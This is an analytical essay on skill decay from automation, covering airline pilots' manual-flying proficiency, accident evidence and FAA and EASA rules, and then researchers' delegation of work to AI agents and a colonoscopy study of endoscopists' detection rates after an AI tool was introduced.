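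The NTSB thought that with more opportunity to fly the 777 by hand in training, the pilot flying would most likely have trimmed the aircraft better, noticed the falling speed and added power. The NTSB presentation described him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's policy emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. Its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet.

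He may have lacked them for different reasons. He had had little chance to learn visual approaches in a 777, and his misunderstanding of the autothrottle was a gap in knowledge, which the NTSB blamed partly on Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. (His earlier experience as an Airbus A320 captain may also have misled him. As NYCAviation pointed out, Airbus's system adds full power by itself at critically low speeds and Boeing's does not.) He must have learned to watch the airspeed long before, but the NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, all of which can affect a pilot whose skills are intact. The monitoring pilot, an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, also reacted too late, though he wasn't flying by hand.

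A Wall Street Journal analysis cited by NYCAviation found that crews from every airline abandoned more landings than usual at San Francisco while the glideslope, a landing aid, was out. Foreign airlines did so 37% more often than US ones, and Asiana had the highest number. This suggests that many crews found the approach difficult without the glideslope. But abandoning a bad approach is the correct response, so a high count could come from good judgement as well as poor flying, or from more flights.

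### Accidents that began with a fault in the aircraft

People also blamed pilots' skills for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes: Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 in March 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS. A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, according to *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

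*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including mistakes by the crew as well as faults in design and maintenance. James Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about accidents, worried that the focus on Boeing would obscure the need for better pilot training. His concern is reasonable, since a crew's errors can still do harm when the design is also bad.

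But these crashes are weak evidence that automation had eroded anyone's skill. The US House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for not informing pilots about MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond if the software misfired. The accident crews responded differently, partly because they faced several alerts at once. This doesn't show that they were less skilled than pilots were before automation. Nobody has shown that a crew with more hand-flying practice would have recognised the problem in time.

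Other crews coped when their systems failed. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) lists several. Two US aviation safety committees had set up the working group, which consisted of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' representatives and researchers. In August 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth let the flight computer and autopilot use readings from a sensor that the system had already identified as faulty. The manuals had no specific instructions for this, so the crew had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. The report also lists Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 on which an engine broke apart in 2010.

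In a third example, US Airways flight 1549, the captain's judgment and the automation both helped. After birds disabled both engines in January 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, which the NTSB judged the option with the best chance of survival. The aircraft's stall protection was still working, and the NTSB found that it had helped.

All these crews flew highly automated aircraft. We need to consider both the crashes and the successes to judge how automation affects pilots, because the crashes alone might suggest that it leaves them helpless and the successes alone that it does no harm.

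### Why accident reports can't give a rate of skill loss

To find out how often pilots fail when they have to take over from automation, we would need

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{bad takeovers}}{\text{bad takeovers} + \text{good takeovers}}$$

Accident reports cover only some of the manual takeovers that go badly. Most successful takeovers go unrecorded, because investigators have no accident to examine when a crew disconnects a malfunctioning autopilot and lands normally.

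The working group reviewed 26 accidents and found that investigators had identified a manual handling error in over 60% of them. The group had selected accidents that involved management of the flight path, and it warned that its figures don't represent how often such errors happen. It also defined handling errors very broadly, counting a missed taxiway or a wrong brake setting as well as flying too low on an approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many pilots can't fly by hand.

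The group's data on malfunctions show that accident counts can mislead. It had records from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers sat in the cockpit. The observers noted aircraft malfunctions on 20% of these flights, while investigators named a malfunction as a factor in only 15% of the accidents. The accident figure is probably lower because investigators named only malfunctions that contributed to the crash, whereas observers noted even minor faults, and not because malfunctions make flying safer. The flight records also show that crews regularly deal with malfunctions, which accident reports alone would not reveal.

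Hindsight affects which errors look important. The Asiana crew broke a sensible rule by continuing below 500 feet, and their decision looks reckless because we know how the flight ended. Many other crews break the same rule without an accident. On the observed flights, crews landed safely after 97% of unstabilised approaches (those that did not meet the required limits for speed, path or descent rate). They landed within all limits in 87% of cases and exceeded some limit in 10%, for example by landing slightly long.

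In the remaining 3% of cases, the crew abandoned the landing and climbed away, and 98% of those climbs exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. This is some of the better evidence from routine flights that pilots are weak at a manoeuvre they rarely practise. It doesn't show that their skill has decayed, because the manoeuvre is difficult and many pilots may never have flown it well. A hurried climb after a poor approach is also harder than a planned one.

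Investigators' findings also get distorted in retelling. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation article, listed events in which authorities had supposedly cited poor manual flying. In one, a helicopter hit an unlit crane in London. The official causes were that the pilot turned towards the crane and saw it too late or not at all. In another, an Airbus crew landed on the wrong runway at Casablanca after failing to anticipate a visual approach. Neither cause is about how well the pilot moved the controls. The article's other main example, an Airbus A310 that struck its tail after a bounced landing in the Azores, is a much better example of poor manual flying.

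Voluntary reports by pilots cover many more events than accident investigations do, but they have a similar problem. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes (2011) compared reports of unstabilised approaches from traditional and highly automated cockpits, found no significant difference, and concluded that such reports couldn't settle the question. Because pilots choose what to report, a difference in reports could reflect their willingness to report, and a real difference in skill could easily stay hidden.

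### What pilots say about their skills and practice

The Flight Safety Foundation reported that 43% of pilots in a 1998 Australian survey said their manual skills had declined since they began flying advanced aircraft. The figures in Ebbatson's and Gillen's later samples were close to 80%, but the surveys asked different groups of pilots, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) described a European survey in which 80% of 151 respondents agreed that skills decline through lack of practice. That is an opinion about pilots in general, and someone could agree with it while believing that their own flying was fine.

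Pilots are probably more reliable about how often they practise than about how well they fly. The largest survey of practice is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. It had 5,650 respondents, though many skipped the later questions. IATA asked what percentage of their approaches they flew with various systems off:

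| Systems off | Pilots who answered | Pilots who answered 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 614 (19%) |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | 3,155 | 1,375 (44%) |
| Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | 3,113 | 1,650 (53%) |

So more than half of those who answered got no practice in raw-data approaches on ordinary flights. The first row looks odd, because pilots usually land by hand and must switch off the autopilot to do so. Many respondents presumably took the question to mean flying a longer part of the approach by hand. The last row is less doubtful, since a pilot can land by hand with the flight director still on.

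How much pilots may practise manual flying depends a lot on where they work. About 57% of respondents in Europe said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limitations, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. The overall figure of 36% therefore depends on where the respondents worked, and only 4% worked in North America, far below its share of the world's airline flying.

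About 37% of the pilots IATA surveyed said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Their reasons included a lack of confidence and fear of punishment, but also fatigue, bad weather and busy airspace, which are often good reasons to leave it on. IATA also asked what pilots do when they lose track of the situation, and 79% said they keep the automation engaged. When asked why, 96% said it was to reduce workload, and only 6% mentioned a lack of confidence in their manual flying. Pilots might underreport this, but the answers don't suggest that most of them leave the autopilot on because they are afraid to fly manually.

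The survey is much better evidence that many pilots lack practice than that their manual skill has degraded, because nobody tested how the respondents flew. IATA therefore went too far in concluding that it confirmed a degradation of manual skill in a significant number of pilots. However, the simulator studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and colleagues give reason to think that lack of practice affects how precisely pilots fly.

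### Flight data and the fear of being flagged

Many airlines use software to search recorded flight data for deviations, such as an approach flown too fast. These programmes could in principle provide a record of ordinary flights with good and bad outcomes, which accident reports lack. But they also affect how pilots fly. Several respondents to IATA's survey said they left the autopilot on because their airline punished deviations.

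Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a presentation by Sunjoo Advani on a more recent survey. His company surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Their comments described pilots who avoided hand-flying because they feared that the monitoring system would flag them. Halldale gives no figure for how many respondents made this comment, and these are managers' accounts of pilots' motives, but they agree with what pilots themselves told IATA.

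About 30% of the airlines admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. All the European airlines said they did know, but Advani doubted some of these answers because the safety department, rather than the training department, often monitored the pilots. Respondents also commented that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones do, which, if common, means that the pilots who most need to acquire the skill get the least chance to do so.

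The article also describes a separate analysis of flight data from one large airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots began making excessive back-and-forth rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings that followed were not necessarily classed as bad, so a system that flags only poor outcomes could miss the problem. This resembles Ebbatson's finding that rough handling shows up more clearly in a pilot's control movements than in the aircraft's path.

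It's hard to say whether these pilots had lost a skill or had learned a poor technique to begin with, because the article gives no earlier data on them and no comparison with pilots who hand-fly more often. In *Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021), Advani explains that pilots learn manual flying in light aircraft, which handle very differently from large jets, and that airlines then concentrate on procedures. If the rudder habit dates from that early training, more hand-flying might reinforce it unless an instructor corrects it.

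Fear of monitoring can also lead pilots to hand-fly less, which can make an airline's safety data improve while their manual skill declines. Suppose that pilots fly 40% of approaches by hand and the monitoring system flags 1% of those. If they cut hand-flying to 10% of approaches, the number of flagged manual approaches falls by half even if their error rate doubles. According to Pierobon, some airlines restrict manual practice because of past incidents attributed to manual flying. This may well reduce incidents at first, but any loss of skill would take longer to appear.

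### The long-run accident rate

Flying became much safer as automation spread, which is some evidence that automation did not make pilots dangerously incompetent. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US partnership of government and industry, set out in 1998 to cut the country's airline fatality rate by 80% by 2007, and it reported a reduction of 83%. In 2013 the working group described the accident rate as the lowest ever. In 2020 IATA reported that accidents involving loss of control in flight had also become less frequent, although loss of control was still the leading cause of fatal accidents.

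This is strong evidence against the claim that automation has made airline travel more dangerous overall. It says much less about pilots' skill, because the risk from takeovers has two parts:

$$\text{accidents per flight} = \text{takeovers per flight} \times \text{share of takeovers that end in an accident}$$

Suppose that crews once had to make a difficult takeover on one flight in 10,000 and that 1% of these takeovers ended in an accident. That gives one accident per million flights. If better systems reduce takeovers to one flight in 100,000, but the share ending in an accident doubles to 2% because crews are less practised, the overall rate still falls by a factor of five, to 0.2 accidents per million flights.

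We also can't tell from the accident rate how much of the improvement came from automation, because over the same period engines became more reliable, simulators and crew training improved, and aircraft gained systems that warn of nearby terrain and other traffic. The terrain warnings alone prevented many crashes that had little to do with hand-flying skill. Experts whom Pierobon interviewed partly attributed more recent improvements to upset prevention and recovery training, which airlines expanded after several prominent accidents. If they're right, the record is good partly because the industry took the loss of manual skill seriously.

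A falling accident rate can make handling errors look more common. If handling accidents drop from 30 to 20 and all others drop from 70 to 20, handling errors rise from 30% of accidents to 50%. IATA's statement that loss of control is the leading cause of fatal accidents could therefore be true whether pilots fly as well as they ever did or fly worse but have to take over less often. To find out which is the case, airlines would have to record how crews perform in takeovers that end well. Pierobon reports that the European regulator has supported an international study group to collect data on manual flying.

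## What regulators required and what they only advised

Regulators responded to the loss of manual skill by requiring pilots to fly by hand in simulators. For passenger flights, they mostly encouraged hand-flying but left the airlines to decide whether to allow it.

The FAA makes the rules for US airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is its counterpart in Europe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body, sets standards that countries then write into their own rules. The main responses since 2013 were:

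| Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | FAA safety alert on manual flying | Advisory |
| April 2013 | EASA bulletin on manual flying | Advisory |
| November 2013 | FAA training rule, with five years to comply | Binding |
| November 2014 | ICAO standards on upset training take effect | For countries to adopt |
| January 2016 | Inspector general's audit of the FAA | Recommendations to the FAA |
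| May 2017 | Second FAA safety alert | Advisory |
| August 2019 | Four countries' paper to ICAO on automation dependency | Proposal |
| September 2022 | US paper to ICAO on the FAA's draft guidance | Information only |
| November 2022 | FAA guidance on managing the flight path | Advisory |
| June 2025 | Revised EASA bulletin | Advisory |

### The first alerts

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a short alert to airlines, warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from an undesired state. The agency encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low. It also wanted airlines to provide these opportunities to pilots on long flights with extra crew, who get less practice because they take turns at the controls.

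The FAA justified the alert by citing a recent analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors. But the alert contains no figures, so we can't tell whether pilots were making more errors per hour of hand-flying.

EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* gave similar advice in April 2013. EASA noted that European airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation at all times except takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain height. Since the recommendations were not mandatory, an airline at either extreme could keep its policy.

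### The crash behind the training rule

The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) was the binding response. It required simulator exercises similar to those the BEA recommended after Air France 447, but Congress had ordered stall training because of a different crash. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, and neither pilot noticed that it was losing speed. When the stick shaker warned of a stall, the captain pulled the control column back instead of pushing it forward. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground.

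Investigators of this accident found that the pilot had shown continued weaknesses in basic aircraft control and instrument flying in several evaluations over three years. That record fits a skill never properly acquired at least as well as one that had faded, so the accident isn't a clear case of skill lost to automation.

The FAA's 2013 rule requires all pilots to practise certain manoeuvres. It also requires airlines to review each pilot's training record, give extra training to those who struggle, and track them afterwards. The FAA had recommended such remedial programmes in 2006, and by January 2010 it had confirmed that every airline had one. Later that year, Congress directed the FAA to make them compulsory.

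### What a US airline pilot must do

Pilots must show recent landing experience, attend regular simulator sessions and complete specified exercises. *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), lists the exercises. *Pilot qualification: Recent experience*, also in the eCFR, sets the landing requirement.

| Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|
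| Three takeoffs and three landings in the aircraft type | 90 days |
| Recurrent training or a check | 6 months for captains, 12 for first officers |
| Slow flight by hand, at speeds a little above the stall warning | 24 months |
| Flying by hand with unreliable airspeed | 24 months |
| An instrument departure and arrival by hand | 24 months |
| Recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has departed from its intended attitude or speed | 24 months |
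| Recovery from a full stall | 24 months |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months |

Before the 2013 rule, pilots had to train for departures and arrivals and pass checks on them, but they could use the autopilot. The FAA also did not require training in recovery from a full stall or an upset. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the new training requirements. As of July 2026, the regulations still contained those exercises.

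The landing requirement ensures very little practice. A pilot may do all three takeoffs and landings in a simulator, and the rule doesn't specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested landed at more than three times the US minimum rate and still flew less precisely than short-haul first officers.

Pilots who fall below the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, an ILS approach to the lowest permitted height and a landing to a full stop. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights have always routinely renewed their landing currency in simulators, and many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic.

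The simulator exercises are more demanding, but they leave out some of what the earlier experiments found to be weak:

- **Raw-data flying.** The rule requires pilots to fly the departure and arrival manually, but doesn't mention the flight director. In its 2017 alert, the FAA defined manual flying as flying with or without one. A pilot can presumably satisfy the requirement by following the flight director's cues, which Casner and colleagues thought probably does little for scanning skill.
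- **Navigation.** None of the exercises specifically requires a pilot to navigate without the flight management computer, although pilots made some of their largest errors at that task in Casner's experiment.
- **Testing.** Pilots must train in upset recovery, but the FAA dropped its plan to test them on it. Atlas Air had argued that testing would not improve pilots' responses and would have harmful side effects. The FAA agreed that success was hard to quantify because so many variables affect a recovery.

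The two-year interval is also much longer than the four-month gap in the experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, though airline pilots are far more experienced than those students. The FAA chose the interval mainly so that airlines could teach the exercises together and concentrate resources where the agency expected the greatest safety benefit. Pilots practise the early stages of a stall at least once a year, because preventing a stall is easier than recovering from one.

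Compulsory practice can also teach the wrong thing. In 2001, an American Airlines first officer reacted to another aircraft's wake with excessive rudder movements. They broke off the tail fin, and the crash killed 265 people. The NTSB found that an exercise in the airline's simulator training might have led him to overestimate what a wake could do.

A similar concern came up when the FAA was writing the 2013 rule. Its draft guidance had pilots practise slow flight at speeds where the stall warning sounds continuously. The pilots' union ALPA objected that pilots might learn to ignore the warning, and the FAA agreed to a higher speed.

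### The inspector general's audit

The rule was still years from full effect when the DOT Office of Inspector General published its audit in January 2016. The auditors visited nine randomly selected US airlines between March 2014 and November 2015 and found that two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions.

One airline told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's advice to choose moments of low workload, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so in practice the policy allowed almost no hand flying.

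Nine airlines is a small sample. If two of the nine discourage hand-flying, the share among all 81 airlines could be roughly 3% to 60%. The sample also ranged from United Airlines to small operators, so the share of airlines that discourage hand-flying may not match the share of pilots who work for them.

Simulator training did not necessarily include much manual flying. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on it, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of an error. A pilot could therefore pass a check without showing much manual skill.

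The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new exercises would be enough.

They also found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. The 2013 rule requires the pilot who isn't flying to monitor the aircraft, and it requires airlines to include monitoring in scenario-based training, but it doesn't require them to evaluate how well pilots do it.

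### How an airline's hand-flying policy works

The FAA's next alert was more specific about ordinary flights. In the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it recommended that airline policies "permit and encourage" manual flying, at least periodically for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for a whole flight. The captain should decide case by case, after considering:

- weather, terrain and time of day
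- traffic and the demands of air traffic control
- the crew's experience and their physical and mental state
- any faults in the aircraft

A policy like this lets pilots choose how much automation to use. On a quiet, clear afternoon, a crew might agree to fly the arrival with the autopilot off and the flight director on. If that goes well, they might turn off the flight director on a later flight, and then the autothrottle. In heavy traffic or bad weather, or when they are tired, they would leave the automation on. The autopilot is compulsory above 29,000 feet and on some routes that require precise navigation, so most of this practice has to happen during the climb and descent.

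The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on flying by hand at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The simulator studies don't show how many approaches a month are enough to maintain manual skill. A quota could push pilots who are behind on their hours to practise in poor conditions.

But without a quota, a captain can decide against hand-flying on every flight. Each decision may be reasonable, since there is often some traffic, bad weather or an inexperienced first officer. Over a year, the captain could still get almost no practice.

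Airlines have understandable reasons to restrict hand-flying. It takes up much of the flying pilot's attention and gives the monitoring pilot more to do. Pierobon reported that some airlines blame it for incidents they have had. Changes in air traffic management also reduce the opportunities to hand-fly. According to the 2016 audit, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of satellite-based arrivals between 2010 and 2013. These procedures favour automation, and the FAA was introducing them while encouraging pilots to use less of it.

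In *Flightpath Management*, its guidance of November 2022, the FAA repeated most of the 2017 advice and added to it. The agency advised airlines to have a plan for pilots who return after an absence and to give relief pilots regular time at the controls. It also advised them to test pilots with unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

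The same document treats cognitive skill as part of manual flying. The FAA wrote that accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal events, and it linked these errors to deficient cognitive skills. This agrees with Casner's results, and the guidance comes closer than the training rule to covering the skills that Casner's pilots lacked. But the guidance isn't legally binding on airlines. For example, an approach on raw data with one engine out is only a recommended exercise. Pilots must fly an ILS approach by hand with a simulated engine failure, but the requirement doesn't specify raw data.

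### Europe and ICAO

EASA's updated bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025), still encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA noted that the FAA's guidance suggests extensive manual flying is possible in normal operations, and recommended carefully assessing the conditions for practising on commercial flights. It also said the problem did not justify a safety directive, which would have been binding.

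The 2025 revision is slightly weaker than the 2013 original in one respect. EASA originally wanted airlines to agree their conditions for manual flying with the national authority. It now only recommends that they describe the conditions clearly in their manuals.

Europe also requires upset training. Since December 2019, new pilots have had to practise upset recovery in a real aeroplane before training on their first airliner. This rule follows ICAO's standards, which call for training in an aeroplane at the commercial licence stage and in a simulator later. The training prepares pilots for rare emergencies but doesn't give them regular practice in flying an airliner by hand.

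In 2019, the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago complained to ICAO's assembly that ICAO's standards left out many of the manual exercises the FAA required. Their paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, asked ICAO to find out how widespread automation dependency was, decide which manual skills pilots need, and consider new standards.

The four countries reported that manual flying errors caused or contributed to 92% of accidents related to flight path management worldwide between 2009 and 2016. Like the figure of over 60% in the 2013 working group's report, this covers only accidents, so it doesn't measure how often pilots make such errors.

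InterPilot (2019), the magazine of the international pilots' federation, reported that ICAO's work on automation dependency would begin with a panel on training and licensing. Pierobon, in *Training Highlights from ICAO A40*, thought the programme pointed to significant regulatory activity on the subject. Massy-Beresford and Broderick, in *ICAO Study* (Aviation Week), reported that a working group sponsored by ICAO later found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand-flying. The group also thought training and guidance had not kept up with the technology.

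In the second paper to the assembly, ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), the United States asked for much less. It described its draft guidance and invited other countries to review it "for consideration and awareness", but did not propose a standard.

### Risk now against risk later

The main argument for practice on passenger flights is that it adds a little risk on easy days to reduce the risk on a difficult one. Suppose that pilots fly an extra fraction $f$ of their approaches by hand, and that each of these adds an accident risk $a$. Let $t$ be the number of difficult takeovers per flight, and $d$ the reduction in the share of takeovers that end in an accident. The practice reduces accidents overall if

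$$f \times a < t \times d$$

If pilots face a difficult takeover on one flight in 100,000, and practice cuts the share of those takeovers that end in an accident from 2% to 1%, then practice prevents one accident per 10 million flights. If pilots get that practice by flying one extra approach in ten by hand, it is worthwhile only if each such approach adds less than a one-in-a-million risk of an accident.

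These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the FAA and EASA can reasonably disagree. Takeovers are rare, so even a small added risk on ordinary flights can cancel the benefit. The conditions in an airline's policy, such as good weather and light traffic, are meant to keep $a$ low. The FAA's alerts and EASA's bulletins contain no estimate of $a$ or $d$.

Practice in a simulator adds no risk to passengers, so it is easier to require. But simulator time is limited, and the FAA lets airlines apply for permission to use other methods for up to a year if they can show a shortage of suitable simulators. Pilots in a simulator also usually know that something is about to go wrong. Simulators are better for dangerous manoeuvres such as stalls, while ordinary flights allow frequent routine practice at little extra cost.

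### Whether the measures worked

The advice could only work if it led pilots to fly by hand more. The 2016 audit found that the FAA had not determined whether they did so after its 2013 alert. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, so most of them probably couldn't have known either.

The FAA checked whether airlines had adopted remedial training and found that all of them had done so before it became compulsory. Advice can therefore change what airlines do, although in this case the Colgan crash and a public FAA campaign had put them under pressure.

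Later evidence suggests that practice remained uneven. In IATA's 2020 survey, more than half of the respondents said they flew no raw-data approaches on ordinary flights. There is no earlier survey of the same pilots for comparison, and few of them worked in North America. In 2025, EASA described the wide variation in airline policies in almost the same words it had used in 2013. Little may have changed, or EASA may simply have kept the old text.

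We know even less about whether pilots' skills improved. The FAA cited no before-and-after test of manual flying in its 2017 alert, and neither did EASA in its 2025 revision. Because airlines had five years to comply, some could start the new exercises years before others, and the FAA could have compared pilots from early and late starters on a manoeuvre that neither group had rehearsed.

Accident counts can't easily settle the matter. When the FAA wrote the rule, it identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe, or one every two years. If that rate had continued unchanged, the probability of no such accidents in $n$ years would be

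$$P(0) = e^{-0.5n}$$

This falls to 5% only after six years. Even then, the training rule might not be the reason, because US airlines also adopted safety management systems and the FAA raised the requirements for new first officers.

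## Measured skill loss among people who work with AI

Researchers have had much less time than pilots to lose skills to automation. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, so its researchers have delegated work to it for less than two years. AI labs have published detailed figures on how much work agents now do, but only a few studies have taken the AI away and measured how well people work without it. The two most useful studies tested doctors and junior programmers.

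### What researchers delegate

Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished a delegated research task without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

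Success rates also varied widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents that monitored training runs for problems succeeded 79% of the time between August and mid-October, while agents that wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users succeeded only 25% of the time.

OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, not only better agents. With success rates of 79% for monitoring runs and 25% for writing serving code, moving a fifth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by about 11 percentage points, even if the agents had not improved.

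Humans still step in often. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

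According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The three companies' measures differ too much to rank the companies.

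Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. By October, agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. These measures of activity don't show how much of the output was useful or how much code the researchers still wrote themselves.

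The evidence for that is mainly testimony. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that people manage groups of agents instead. According to Hvylya's summary of the interview, Pachocki refused to use even autocomplete until recently. As an executive, Pachocki has an interest in describing OpenAI's product this way, but the usage data make the description believable.

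Kahn also reported that some OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now do that work. Experienced engineers may not miss the sessions much, but newcomers lose a chance to see how colleagues track down a fault and may never learn to do it themselves.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The most often cited study of skill decay among experts who use AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

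*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then active on some dates and inactive on others, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The study mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the tool.

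| Period | AI | Procedures | Procedures with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged almost 28 years in the field. Only four of them had a higher rate after the introduction of AI than before it.

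The two periods are hard to compare because they had different patients. Randomisation determined which patients in the later period had a procedure with AI, but not which patients came before or after the tool arrived. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382.

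The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. They were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, because endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. But the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of patients.

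To see why this matters, it helps to write the detection rate as a product:

$$\text{detection rate} = \text{share of patients with an adenoma} \times \text{share of those in whom the endoscopist finds one}$$

The detection rate depends on both the share of patients who have adenomas and the endoscopists' skill at finding them. With unchanged skill, the rate would still have dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% if the share of patients with adenomas had been 21% lower in the later group. That would be a big change for three months, though perhaps not impossible when a national programme stops and the waiting list changes.

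The procedures with AI offer a rough check, since they involved the same endoscopists in the same months. Budzyń and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which this tool raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did the same here and the endoscopists' own skill was unimpaired, the unassisted rate in the later period should have been about

$$\frac{25.3\%}{1.2} \approx 21.1\%$$

The actual rate was 22.4%, so the later period on its own shows no sign of impairment. On this reading, most of the decline came from differences between the patients in the two periods.

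Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that endoscopists in the earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which would have made the tools look more helpful than they were. The data can't settle this because the estimate is too imprecise. The detection rate with AI was 1.13 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.94 to 1.37, so the tool could have done nothing or helped a great deal.

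The decline was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop was not statistically significant. There's no obvious reason why AI should affect women's skills more. The centres with the highest rates before AI was introduced generally had the largest declines, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones. With so few endoscopists, a handful of people can strongly affect the overall rate.

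The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is mildly reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in detection.

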